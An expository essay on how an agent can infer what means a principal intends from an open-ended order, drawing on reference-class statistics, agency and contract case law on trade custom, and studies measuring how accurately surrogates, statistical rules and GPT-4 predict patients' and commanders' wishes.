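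In the theoretical paper *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos argue that managers in complex environments give their scarce attention to what they already know best, which magnifies small differences between them. In simpler environments the differences shrink, so the position should matter more than the person. If they are right, what others in the trade have done should be a better guide to a head who runs one factory than to one who runs a conglomerate.

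### Doctors with the same title

Doctors give orders too, and researchers have asked large numbers of them what they would do for the same patient. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, spends nearly twice as much per person in some areas as in others, even after adjustment for prices. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) used surveys of doctors and patients to find out why.

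The doctors read about imaginary patients, two of whom, aged 75 and 85, had severe heart failure and were already taking as much medication as could help. Professional guidelines advised against the invasive treatments on offer and called for discussing palliative care. Cutler and colleagues classed cardiologists as "cowboys" if they would usually recommend at least one intensive treatment for each of these patients, and as "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care with both. They classed primary care doctors by their answers about the older patient alone. About a quarter of all the doctors were cowboys and 37 per cent were comforters.

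Across 74 regions, the shares of doctors who were cowboys and comforters explained 36 per cent of the variation in spending on patients in their last two years of life. Adding a measure of how often doctors asked stable patients to return raised the figure above 60 per cent. Patients' preferences alone explained 20 per cent, but they added little once the model included the doctors' answers. Cutler and colleagues estimate that beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence account for 35 per cent of end-of-life spending and 12 per cent of Medicare spending overall, though they call the calculation conjectural.

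They then tried to predict which doctors fell into each group. Specialty, age, sex, board certification, methods of payment, type of practice and sensitivity to outside pressure together explained 6 per cent of the variation in who was a cowboy, 4 per cent in who was a comforter, and 16 per cent in who asked patients back more often than the guidelines advised. Being a cardiologist rather than a primary care doctor raised the chance of being a cowboy by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. It raised the chance of very frequent follow-up by 22 points, although part of that gap may come from the survey, which gave the two groups different patients with different recommended intervals. So a job title can help predict one decision and be nearly useless for predicting another.

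A doctor's type of practice predicted whether they were a cowboy better than their title did. Doctors in group practices were 10 percentage points less likely to be cowboys than those working alone or in pairs, and doctors in hospital-based practices or health maintenance organisations were 17 percentage points less likely. This may be because colleagues and employers limit what doctors do, or because doctors choose workplaces that suit them.

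Where a doctor worked also mattered. Each region in the study had on average only about six cardiologists and eight primary care doctors in the survey, yet their answers predicted what Medicare spent on everyone there. Cutler and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Molitor, which found that cardiologists who moved to a region with more aggressive or less aggressive care changed their practice towards the local norm. An agent working for a doctor who has just moved should therefore give some weight to the habits of her new colleagues as well as her old ones.

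But a region's spending is easier to predict than one doctor's choice. The share of cowboys varied between regions with a standard deviation of 15 points. With about 13 doctors surveyed in each region, chance alone would produce nearly 12 points, by a rough calculation. The regions differ by more than chance, but most of the variation is between doctors in the same region. A health insurer planning its budget can therefore rely on local averages much more than a junior doctor can when one cardiologist tells her to get a patient's symptoms under control.

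### When two classes disagree

The finance director is in John Smith's situation because the head runs a family firm and also has a bank loan. Suppose that 25 per cent of family firms in the record used layoffs, compared with 65 per cent of companies with large loans and 45 per cent of all companies. Only three companies had both a family owner and a large loan, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

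According to *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem*, most philosophers would say that he can draw no conclusion when he knows the frequencies in two classes but not in their overlap. The paper disagrees and argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible. The simplest candidate is the average of the two, 45 per cent. Another method works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

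odds given both features = (odds given the first × odds given the second) / odds among all companies

The odds that a company used layoffs are 0.33 for family firms, 1.86 for indebted companies and 0.82 for all companies. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives odds of about 0.76 for an indebted family firm, or a probability of 43 per cent. This method assumes that family ownership and debt are unrelated among companies that used layoffs, and also among those that didn't.

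The two answers are close here, but they can differ more. If the figure had been 65 per cent for both classes, the average would also be 65 per cent, while the odds method would give 81. The odds method gives a higher figure because it treats each feature as separate evidence that the head is more inclined to layoffs than most. Neither method can detect an interaction between the features. For example, family owners in debt may cut jobs faster than anyone because they fear losing the company to a bank, in which case the true figure could be 90 per cent.

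The finance director can also report the two numbers separately. Telling the head that "family firms mostly avoid layoffs, but companies with loans like ours mostly make them" is more informative than telling the head "43 per cent". Some useful conclusions may also hold for both classes. If hardly any company in either class deferred maintenance, he can treat deferral as unlikely without resolving the dispute about layoffs.

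Finding out why the classes differ is better still. The finance director could do this in an afternoon and learn more than he would from any formula for combining 25 and 65. Perhaps the indebted companies laid people off because their loan agreements limited the wage bill. He can check whether the head's own agreement contains such a limit. If it doesn't, he can go back to the family firms. If it does, he should look for companies with the same clause, whoever owns them.

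### Choosing the class that gives the answer

A finance director can cite the indebted companies to argue for layoffs or the family firms to argue against them. Either way, the figures would be accurate and the head would really belong to the group cited. *A Practical Solution* raises this objection about statistics in court, where each side can pick the classification that helps it, and offers model selection as a way to limit the choice.

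Model selection helps only if the finance director doesn't keep trying features until one passes. A feature with no connection to layoffs has about a 16 per cent chance of passing Akaike's test by luck. If he tries twenty such features, independent of each other, at least one has about a 97 per cent chance of passing, and he could then present it as a real finding. Before he looks at the counts, he should write down which features he will use and why each would affect the choice of means. If he has already seen the counts, he can ask a colleague who hasn't to define the class.

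Even a class he fixes in advance can reflect his wishes, because he may find the reasons for including debt more convincing if he already favours layoffs. He can ask himself whether he would have accepted the same class if it had pointed to the suppliers. He can also show the head the classes he rejected along with the one he used, since she may know at once that the bank has no say in her decisions.

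An adviser who serves hundreds of company heads can compare predictions from different reference classes with what the heads turned out to want, and keep the classes that did best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the reference class problem in this way. Statistical tools can reduce it across all the cases, but they cannot solve it for one person. The finance director has only one head and one order, so he can't test his choice of class this way before he acts.

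## How do courts use custom to read an agent's instructions?

If the finance director guesses wrong, he and the head may argue about what her order allowed. Judges have long settled such arguments between merchants and the people who buy and sell for them. They start from the rule that someone who authorises a task without specifying how to do it also authorises a reasonable way of doing it, and that the usual way counts as reasonable until somebody shows otherwise. The English judge James Willes set out this rule in 1870, and the Calcutta High Court's *Holmes Wilson And Co. Ltd. vs Bata Kristo De* (1927) quotes it at length.

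Lawyers sometimes call the power an agent gets from custom the agent's usual authority. Judges treat a custom as evidence of what was reasonable, and so of what the principal agreed to. That evidence can mislead, because a whole trade can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court found that tugboat owners as a group had been careless in not supplying radios.

### A promise about flour

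An early American example is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Upton v. Suffolk County Mills* (1853). The mills had given Allcott, their general selling agent, no special instructions about how to sell their flour. He promised a buyer that the flour would keep sweet on a sea voyage that crossed the equator twice. The buyer later sued the mills for breach of that promise. The mills had charged nothing extra for the promise, had recorded only the sale in their books, and first heard of the promise when the buyer complained.

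Judge Metcalf held that the mills did not have to honour the promise. An agent with a general power to sell may sell only in the way people usually sell such goods. He may give credit, or guarantee that the goods are sound, if sellers in that business do so. A stockbroker or auctioneer may not sell on credit without the owner's consent, because people do not usually sell shares or auctioned goods that way. Nobody had claimed or shown that flour sellers gave the "hazardous warranty" Allcott gave, so Allcott would have needed express permission to give it.

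The result depended on how narrowly the court described what Allcott had done. Guaranteeing goods may have been common in the flour trade, but guaranteeing them against two crossings of the equator was not. The finance director should be equally careful about what he calls usual. Companies may often renegotiate with suppliers but almost never promise one of them ten years of exclusive business in return for a discount.

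The court's rule is also stricter about rare means than Bayes' rule is. In the finance director's calculation, a means that two companies in 100 have used still has a small probability. But under the rule in *Upton*, an agent has no power to use an unusual means unless his principal has approved it. This makes sense for authority, because a principal can't guard against risks she has no reason to expect.

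The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American law called Restatements. Its second Restatement of Agency (1958) lists trade usage among the circumstances that help to interpret an agent's authority, along with the principal's own business methods and what the agent knows about her aims. Under the third (2006), an agent who knows what his principal meant must follow that meaning. If he doesn't know, he should interpret her words and aims as a reasonable person in his position would. So a finance director who knows that the head hates layoffs can't claim that she authorized them just because everybody else makes them.

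### Instructions the buyer never saw

In *Wait v. Borne*, a New York case, the makers of a new oil for treating wool sent an agent called Tucker to introduce it to carpet manufacturers. He guaranteed one manufacturer that the oil was equal to any on the market and would not damage its goods. The makers gave evidence that they had expressly told him not to give such a guarantee. The manufacturer discovered a problem only after it had used all the oil in its carpets.

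After a first trial, the appeal court ordered a second because the buyers had offered no evidence that agents in the trade usually gave guarantees. At the second trial, both sides called witnesses, who contradicted one another, and the jury found that the guarantee was customary and the custom reasonable. Judge Adams upheld the verdict. He held that the makers' instructions to Tucker mattered little because the buyers had not known about them. Buyers who know what agents in a trade can usually promise may assume that an agent in that trade can promise it too.

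The oil makers lost even though, by their own evidence, they had intended the opposite of what Tucker did. The court was deciding who should bear a loss. The makers had chosen Tucker and could have warned his customers, while the buyers had no way to discover a private instruction. The instruction presumably still counted between the makers and Tucker, and the makers could have sought to recover their loss from him.

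Some fruit sellers in California told their brokers in Birmingham, Alabama, to take orders subject to confirmation, and later sent them a telegram naming a lowest price for dried grapes. Two witnesses testified that, by the custom of the trade, a telegram that gave a price without reserving confirmation allowed a broker to sell outright, whatever his earlier instructions. The brokers showed the telegram to a buyer and sold 800 sacks. The sellers refused to deliver, and the Supreme Court of Alabama ordered them to pay $945 in *Cawthon v. A. Lusk & Co* (1892). The court presumed that a principal consents to his agent acting as honest and diligent agents in that business do, generally even if the principal hasn't heard of their customs.

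A court can rule against a principal without deciding what he intended. If the finance director built his repertoire from law reports, he might mistakenly list the oil makers among the companies that wanted their agents to give guarantees. An outsider could also hold the head of his company to a deal she never wanted. If finance directors usually have the power to sign supply contracts, a supplier who signs one with him in good faith can probably enforce it, even if she had privately told him to leave the suppliers alone.

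### How a task is done and what the task is

Willes was one of four judges who heard *Mollett and Another v. Robinson* in the Court of Common Pleas in July 1870. In his view, custom can govern how an agent performs a task, and so bind even a principal who has never heard of it, but it cannot change the task's "intrinsic character". The dispute reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, four years later.

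Robinson, a merchant in Liverpool, ordered brokers in London to buy tallow for him. London tallow brokers had a custom of buying large quantities in their own names and then allotting parts to their clients. Robinson's brokers did this and sent him notes stating that they had bought on his account. The price fell, Robinson learned of the custom, and he refused to accept the tallow. The brokers resold it and sued him for the difference.

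Robinson won in the House of Lords in *Robinson v. Mollett* (1875). The custom existed, but he hadn't known of it, and it turned the brokers he had hired into sellers. A broker who buys for a client should want a low price and good tallow, but if he is selling his own stock, he gains from a high price and can pass off poor goods. The Lords also held that Robinson had no duty to ask whether the market had unusual customs.

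Brett, one of the judges who advised the Lords, explained that a custom can bind an outsider who has never heard of it, because he has chosen to deal in a market where everyone else knows and follows it. But Brett thought merchants generally adopted such customs to get around legal rules they found annoying, so he proposed asking whether this one favoured the brokers so much that it was unjust to their clients. His suspicion is useful to anyone who consults a record of past practice, because agents may have made a practice common for their own convenience.

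The Calcutta judgment goes further. A dealer had ordered import merchants to buy steel on his account. They bought it in their own name, on terms less favourable to the purchaser, and charged him the prices in his order. Their claim against him failed. Judge Page added that such a custom would not bind a principal merely because he knew about it, since the better he knew it, the more likely he was to have chosen contrary words to exclude it. This applies Grice's reasoning about silence to a principal's explicit words.

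Willes's test easily separates some ways of cutting costs from others. A hiring freeze, new supplier terms and layoffs are all ways of doing what the head asked. If the finance director gives the cleaning contract to a company he secretly owns, he has become a seller like the tallow brokers, even if the price is lower than before. If he relabels repairs as investment so that they no longer count as operating costs, the reported total falls but the company spends as much as ever. He could not defend this by showing that half the trade does it.

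It is harder to tell whether the instruction covers deferred maintenance. Deferring maintenance reduces this year's spending but doesn't make the company cheaper to run, and "cut costs by 10 per cent" could mean either. The finance director has to know why she wants the cut before he can apply the test. If she only needs to meet the terms of a bank loan by December, he may have authority to put off the overhaul.

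### Which evidence comes first

Courts often have better evidence of what someone meant than the custom of the trade. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states have adopted for commercial dealings, ranks the kinds of evidence. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), directs courts to read them as consistent with one another whenever that is reasonable. If it isn't, they prevail in this order:

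1. Express terms: what the parties put into words.
2. Course of performance: what one party has repeatedly done under this agreement, while the other knew about it, could have objected and did not.
3. Course of dealing: how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions.
4. Usage of trade: a practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people can expect it in this transaction.

These rules cover contracts, not orders inside a company, but the ranking makes sense for the finance director too, because each kind of evidence is closer to this person and this order than the one below it in the list. Suppose companies in the trade usually cut costs by laying people off, but this head chose new supplier terms the last time she made cuts. He then knows what she did herself, though under other conditions. If she has also read three monthly reports this year listing the vacancies he left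 unfilled, and raised no objection, he has evidence about her attitude to this very cut. If she has explicitly told him to leave the vacancies unfilled, he hardly needs to infer anything.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts § 202* and the section after it give reasons for the same order. People are free to depart from the customs of their trade and from their own habits, so their words for this occasion come first. Their conduct under the agreement comes next, because they know best what they meant. Conduct on a single occasion is not enough, however, and self-serving conduct carries no weight. The finance director couldn't prove what the head wanted by pointing to vacancies he had left unfilled without telling her.

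Usage of trade comes last partly because a party may not know about it. Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, points out that people can't help knowing about their own earlier dealings with each other, whereas someone who enters a trade becomes subject to usages he may never have heard of. One American court held a fabric buyer to a trade association's meaning of "first quality", although the buyer neither belonged to the association nor knew that meaning.

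*Robinson v. United States*, which is unrelated to the tallow merchant's case, shows how the second and fourth kinds of evidence can conflict. A contract to supply the government with barley did not say whether to deliver it in sacks or loose. The contractors delivered it in sacks from July through December 1867. In January they brought it loose in wagons, and the officer at the post refused it. The government's lawyer then asked a grain dealer about the usage of the trade. Under the Code's order, the months of deliveries in sacks would count for more than the dealer's answer.

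In Bayesian terms, trade usage supplies the prior, and the other three kinds of evidence are specific to the people concerned. But a ranking is cruder than Bayes' rule, because it doesn't let an overwhelming custom outweigh an ambiguous remark. The Code reduces this problem by telling courts to use the ranking only if they can't reasonably read the evidence as consistent. In one of the Restatement's examples, a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that the trade treats 49.5 per cent as equivalent. The custom then explains the words without contradicting them.

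Courts disagree about how far that can go. Farnsworth compares two cases. In the first, a New York petrol station's franchise agreement let either side end it on 90 days' notice, and the operator wanted to prove that oil companies customarily renewed unless the operator had broken the contract. The court refused to hear the evidence. In the second, a fertiliser contract required the buyer to take at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year, and the buyer wanted to prove that, by custom, such figures were only projections. A federal appeals court held that the jury should have heard the evidence. Both courts required the custom to be consistent with the contract, but applied that requirement in opposite ways.

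### How courts learn what is usual

A custom can help show what someone meant only if the custom exists. Defenders of the Code had assumed that parties would prove customs with independent experts, written trade rules or figures on how often people followed a practice. In *Custom in the Courts*, Bernstein (2015) checked this assumption by collecting 173 sales cases from 1970 to 2007 in which somebody had relied on trade usage. She could find out what evidence the parties had offered in 103 of them.

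In 68.4 per cent of the trials Bernstein studied where the court found that a trade usage existed, the only evidence of it came from the parties or their employees. Witnesses from outside the two businesses testified in at most 31.5 per cent. Parties tried to introduce trade codes in 11 per cent of all the cases in the study, and courts admitted them in 6 per cent. Nobody in these cases used statistics to show how regularly traders followed the practice. The finance director's count of 100 companies would have been better evidence of frequency than any of these courts received.

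In one trial about a used combine harvester, a lawyer asked an employee of the seller, who had worked with farm machinery for forty years, whether sellers customarily gave warranties on such machines. He answered "no" and said nothing else about the custom. A second employee agreed that the seller's repair policy was standard in the trade, and the court found that the custom existed.

Bernstein also found that judges rarely rejected an alleged custom because it contradicted a contract's plain words. In six of the interpretation cases that went to trial, the contract's ordinary meaning conflicted with a trade meaning. In five of these, the court accepted the trade meaning or indicated that a lower court should. "Shipment in September–October" could thus mean delivery in October or November. Under the Code, express terms take priority over custom, but many judges treated a custom as consistent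 with the express terms unless it completely negated them.

Even with better statistics, a court could misread custom. Bernstein imagines a study of 100 contracts for 100 bales of hay a month. In a third of them the buyer accepted 80 bales, in a third 100, and in a third 120. A court might conclude that "100 bales" means anything from 80 to 120. But perhaps these buyers and sellers trusted each other, and every delivery of 80 was followed by one of 120. That is different from a seller delivering 85 because the price has just jumped and he does not expect to deal with the buyer again. Heads may similarly let a trusted finance director put off an overhaul because they expect him to catch up next year. The record would show that they accepted the delay, though they might never have agreed to it as a general policy.

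Bernstein concludes that courts should rely more on the written agreement, at least between businesses. Kraus and Walt's *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (2000) answers critics of the Code. They compare ways of reading contracts by adding what parties spend on spelling out their terms to what they lose when courts misread them. Gillette (2004) observes that spelling out terms is expensive if courts insist on plain meaning, because traders who use words in a special sense must then explain them. In an 1832 English case that Farnsworth cites, for example, a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200.

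The defence depends on how often judges misread custom. Suppose 1,000 pairs of traders would each spend £50 writing a custom into their contract, or £50,000 in total. If they leave it out, ten of the contracts end up in court, and each wrong ruling costs somebody £10,000. Leaving it out is cheaper if judges misread fewer than five of the ten. Bernstein's evidence suggests that judges misread more than the defenders assumed. She adds that custom can make contracts longer, since traders who want the plain meaning may have to exclude each custom by name.

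She acknowledges that her figures have limits. They come from published cases, which may differ from the many disputes that judges decide without a written opinion. In about three-quarters of the cases, the other side raised a legal objection to the evidence instead of arguing that it was too weak. Some employees may have needed to say so little because nobody in the trade doubted what they said. Her study is therefore stronger as a criticism of how courts establish customs than as proof that most of the customs were imaginary.

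### Rules that make people speak

When a contract leaves something out, a court needs a default, a rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. The obvious choice is the rule most people in their position would have wanted, and trade usage is a convenient guide to that. But the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that courts should sometimes choose a rule the better-informed party would dislike, to give that party a reason to share what it knows before the deal.

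In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for repair. The mill stood idle, and its owners sued for their lost profits. The court rejected the claim because the carrier had no reason to foresee that the mill would be unable to run. Under that rule, a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

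The head and the finance director each know something the other doesn't: she knows how she feels about layoffs, and he knows when the supply contracts run out and what postponing the overhaul would cost. If he may use the usual means by default unless she objects, she has a reason to tell him her view, provided she knows what the usual means are. A default that forbids layoffs and deferrals without her approval would give him a reason to tell her about the contracts and the overhaul, although asking about everything has its own drawbacks.

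Ayres and Gertner's argument also implies that a default need not reflect what anyone intended. A court can refuse a miller his lost profits without believing that he meant to bear the loss. Similarly, if a company's rules forbid layoffs without written approval, a finance director without that approval must not lay anyone off, but he can't infer from the rule that the head would have refused.

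## How often is the inference right?

Courts decide who must bear a loss, often without finding out what the principal had in mind. Measuring how often an agent would guess correctly requires asking principals what they want, having other people or a formula predict their answers, and comparing the two. Researchers have done this with patients and army officers. The predictions were right between about a third and nearly four-fifths of the time, and much of the difference probably comes from how hard the questions were.

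### What a good score has to beat

In the finance director's record of 100 companies, 40 per cent froze hiring. An agent who served many heads like those in the record, and always guessed a freeze, would be right 40 per cent of the time without knowing anything about any of them. He would do worse if he varied his guesses to match the record, naming the freeze for 40 per cent of the heads, new supplier terms for 30 per cent, and so on. His chance of being right would then be

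0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 0.30

An agent who picked one of the five means at random would be right 20 per cent of the time. One who is right 40 per cent of the time has done twice as well as chance, but he has shown no insight into the people he works for.

He should do better if he listens to what the heads say. In the invented figures used earlier, about 26 per cent of heads would add the words "without hurting service". For those heads, his best guess is new supplier terms, which is right 57 per cent of the time. For the rest, it is still a freeze, which is right 43 per cent of the time. Overall he would be right about 47 per cent of heads, 7 points more than with the record alone.

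The agent's score also depends on how the means are grouped. If he only had to guess whether a head meant to save on staff or on something else, he would be right 60 per cent of the time by guessing "staff", because that covers both freezes and layoffs. His score would rise by 20 points although he had learned nothing new.

To compare scores on different questions, one can calculate how much of the possible improvement over the most common answer a method achieves:

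gain = (accuracy − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the most common answer)

For an agent who is right 70 per cent of the time, the gain depends heavily on the question:

| Share of the most common answer | Agent's accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 50% |
| 65% | 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 70% | −50% |

In the last row, the agent would have done better to give everyone the same answer.

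Accuracy also has an upper limit because people don't always agree with themselves. If the head would choose a freeze this week and new supplier terms next week on the same facts, no method can predict her perfectly. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes "digital twins", language models that receive one person's answers to a long survey and predict that person's answers to other questions. Across 17 tasks, the twins were right 71.72 per cent of the time on average. That was 87.67 per cent of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, which implies that people matched themselves only about 82 per cent of the time. The twins also beat random guessing, which is an easier test than beating the most common answer.

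### A rule for patients who cannot answer

The closest case in which accuracy has been measured comes from medicine. When a patient is unconscious or too confused to decide, and has left no instructions, most American states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to make the decision the patient would have made. An agent who can't ask a principal which means she would choose has much the same task.

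*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compares surrogates' predictions of what patients want with those of a rule based on what Americans in general want. It starts from a review of 16 earlier studies in which patients said whether they would want treatments such as ventilation or resuscitation in imagined situations, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, who produced 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68 per cent of the time.

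To build the rule, Shalowitz and colleagues searched for surveys of what people want. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other surveys suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it has even a 1 per cent chance of returning them to a condition they find acceptable. The resulting rule has two parts:

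- Predict that the patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate.
- Predict that she does not want it if there is more than a 99 per cent chance that she will permanently be unable to do these things.

The rule takes no account of the patient's age, religion or character. Many scenarios gave the odds in words, so Shalowitz and colleagues had to adjust the rule before they could test it. One scenario, for example, asked people to imagine being in a coma after a stroke and "unlikely" to wake. They made the rule predict refusal when a scenario described the prospects in negative terms, and acceptance when the terms were positive.

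They then left out any scenario that did not involve a life-saving treatment, did not describe the treatment or the patient's likely condition afterwards, or lacked figures on what patients had chosen. They also left out scenarios that ended in a condition for which the surveys gave no public view. On the remaining scenarios, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent.

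Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, had already reported a similar result. They asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four treatments in nine imagined illnesses, and asked each patient's chosen surrogate to predict the patient's answers. The surrogates were no more accurate than a model that predicted the most common choice.

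### Why the rule scores so well

The rule's score of 78.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks because of how Shalowitz and colleagues calculated it. In each scenario, the rule makes the same prediction for everybody, so its score is the percentage of patients who gave that answer. If 80 per cent of patients refuse resuscitation in a coma, the rule is right 80 per cent of the time. The overall figure therefore mainly measures how much patients agreed with one another.

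Patients could only accept or refuse, so at least half of them always chose the more common answer. When an agent has five means to choose from, the most common one can be right much less than half the time, like the freeze in the cost example.

The exclusions probably helped as well. Surrogates scored 10 points higher on the remaining scenarios than in the full review, and Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that many of these scenarios were easier because they involved familiar things such as coma and resuscitation. The rule wasn't scored on the conditions it doesn't cover, so this comparison can't show whether people agree about those conditions enough for any general rule to reach even 68 per cent.

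The surveys behind the rule and the answers used to test it both came from people imagining an illness. Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what she wants now, so they can't check whether she would still make the choice she imagined. Shalowitz and colleagues think surrogates may do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb medical facts under stress. Stress doesn't affect the rule, but it would be wrong about a real patient if illness had changed what she wanted.

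Two methods with equal scores can also make different mistakes. Suppose that 78 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 22 would accept it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 78 times but wrong about every patient who wants treatment. Surrogates who are right about 68 of the 78 who would refuse and 10 of the 22 who would accept also score 78. When these surrogates say that a patient would want treatment, they are right 10 times in 20, though only 22 per cent of all the patients want it. Their opinions are therefore useful even though their overall score is no better than the rule's. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest, among other possible uses, giving surrogates the rule's prediction as an aid.

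Likewise, even if a finance director who has worked with the head for years predicts her choices no better than the trade record does, he may still notice when she is about to do something unusual. But he shouldn't assume that being close to her makes him good at predicting her choices. In the 16 studies, surrogates whom patients had picked were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than others. Smucker and colleagues also found that discussion made no difference.

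### Predictors that look at the person

Shalowitz and colleagues expected a rule to improve once it accounted for personal characteristics. *Patient preference predictors revisited* describes a "race" to build increasingly personal predictors, driven by the belief that more detailed data and artificial intelligence will bring predictions closer to what patients want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working patient preference predictor that learns from data. Its developers tried to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, using answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a large survey of older people. One model used only demographic facts, another used information that hospital records would probably contain, and a third added details of what the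 person cared about. The developers trained each model on four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test.

The three models predicted participants' wishes with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy. All three, including one that used only demographic facts, were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

That is 8 points below the crude American rule, but the question was harder. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* uses the Swiss part of the same survey from 2019 and 2020 and reports that 58.6 per cent of 1,430 people wanted resuscitation. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* used a slightly different sample from those years, weighted it to represent the population, and found that 65.2 per cent did. If the 1,811 participants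 had similar views, someone who predicted "yes" for all of them would have been right about 59 to 65 per cent of the time. The best model would then have added 5 to 12 points, a gain of roughly 16 to 29 per cent by the formula above. This is only an estimate, because the samples differ.

People in the Swiss survey agreed much more about life-prolonging treatment, which 92.2 per cent would forgo if there were a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. Predicting that everyone would refuse it would beat the best resuscitation model by more than 20 points, without using any data about individuals. A third question divided people again, with 59.2 per cent willing to be less alert in return for the best relief of pain and other distress. Predicting the majority answer to all three questions would be right 70 per cent of the time on average, almost exactly the best model's accuracy on resuscitation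 alone.

### Predicting a mistaken choice

The Swiss figures also suggest that these predictors may be predicting poorly informed preferences. Only 9.3 per cent of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital has at most a 25 per cent chance of surviving until discharge. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for social, regional and health differences.

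If the whole difference were due to what people knew, informing everyone else would reduce the share who want resuscitation from about 65 per cent to 49, and the majority answer would change. That assumption is doubtful, because people who already dislike the idea of resuscitation may have read more about it. Still, a predictor can be right 70.6 per cent of the time about what people say and less often about what they would say if they knew the odds.

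If the principal has no means in mind, an agent needs to know which means he would choose if he knew the facts. A record of choices by people who lacked those facts may only predict a mistake that the principal could easily correct.

### Learning from the patient's own answers

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a patient's choices from the same patient's previous choices. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose between two treatments in each of 48 questions. The treatments differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. The researchers gave 28 of each patient's choices to the language model GPT-4, which predicted the other 20.

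GPT-4 was right 70.5 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 72.7) when it was given the same 28 questions for every patient, and 69.9 per cent (66.9 to 72.9) when Cheng and colleagues picked the questions at random. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

This evidence is closer to what the Uniform Commercial Code calls course of dealing than to usage of trade, because it comes from the person herself. The study didn't test a record of other people's choices. But its results suggest that such a record might be useful when few of the person's own choices are known. With five examples of the patient's choices, GPT-4 was hardly better than a coin toss, and it did better only after seeing more. The finance director may have seen the head cut costs only once or twice.

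GPT-4 also did better when the two treatments differed more noticeably. If one treatment offers much longer survival at a similar cost, most patients would presumably choose it, so a predictor with no information about the individual would also do well on those questions. Synthetic patients may also be more consistent than real ones, which would make them easier to predict.

Whether 70 per cent is good depends on the comparison. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), an earlier conference presentation of the work, concludes that GPT-4 surpassed caregivers. It puts their typical accuracy at 50 per cent, no better than random guessing. Cheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performed about as well as surrogates, which fits better with the 68 per cent surrogate accuracy that Shalowitz and colleagues derived from the 16 studies.

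*CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), on patients whose preferences fell into several groups, reports that GPT-4's stated confidence was 75.6 after one example and about 79 after three or five. These figures can't be compared directly with the 53 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found with five examples, because the patients and questions were different. Still, such high confidence after a single choice resembles the overconfidence that Arcanjo and colleagues found, and the presentation calls for more work on calibration, or whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

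### Company commanders and their superiors

Armies regularly give orders that leave the means open, which are very different from a patient's yes or no. Plans often fail on contact with the enemy, so American orders include a statement of "commander's intent", which gives the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. Subordinates are meant to use it to choose new means when the planned ones no longer work.

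*Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes research on whether senior commanders manage to convey their intent to subordinates who have to adapt a plan out of the commanders' sight. In Shattuck's experiment, the commanders of four active-duty US Army battalions each received an order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. They had a week to turn it into an order for their own battalion, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and present them to their battalion commander.

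The battalion and company commanders then considered two invented reports from the battlefield. In one, the company could no longer carry out its task but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each subordinate to do, and the company commanders, who had not heard these answers, said what they would do. Finally, the battalion commanders saw the company commanders' responses and judged whether the responses matched their intent.

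With four battalions, four company commanders in each and two reports, there were 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses. In three of those, the company commander had misread the information and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In another three, the action differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was thinking along the right lines. The success rate therefore depends on what counts as success:

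| What counts as success | Episodes out of 32 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted the response | 17 | 53% |
| The response was the expected one | 14 | 44% |
| The response was the expected one, and not by coincidence | 11 | 34% |

The top row measures something like approval, and the middle row measures whether the subordinate found the means the superior would have chosen. Six of the 17 accepted responses show why an agent shouldn't take a principal's satisfaction as proof that he understood her.

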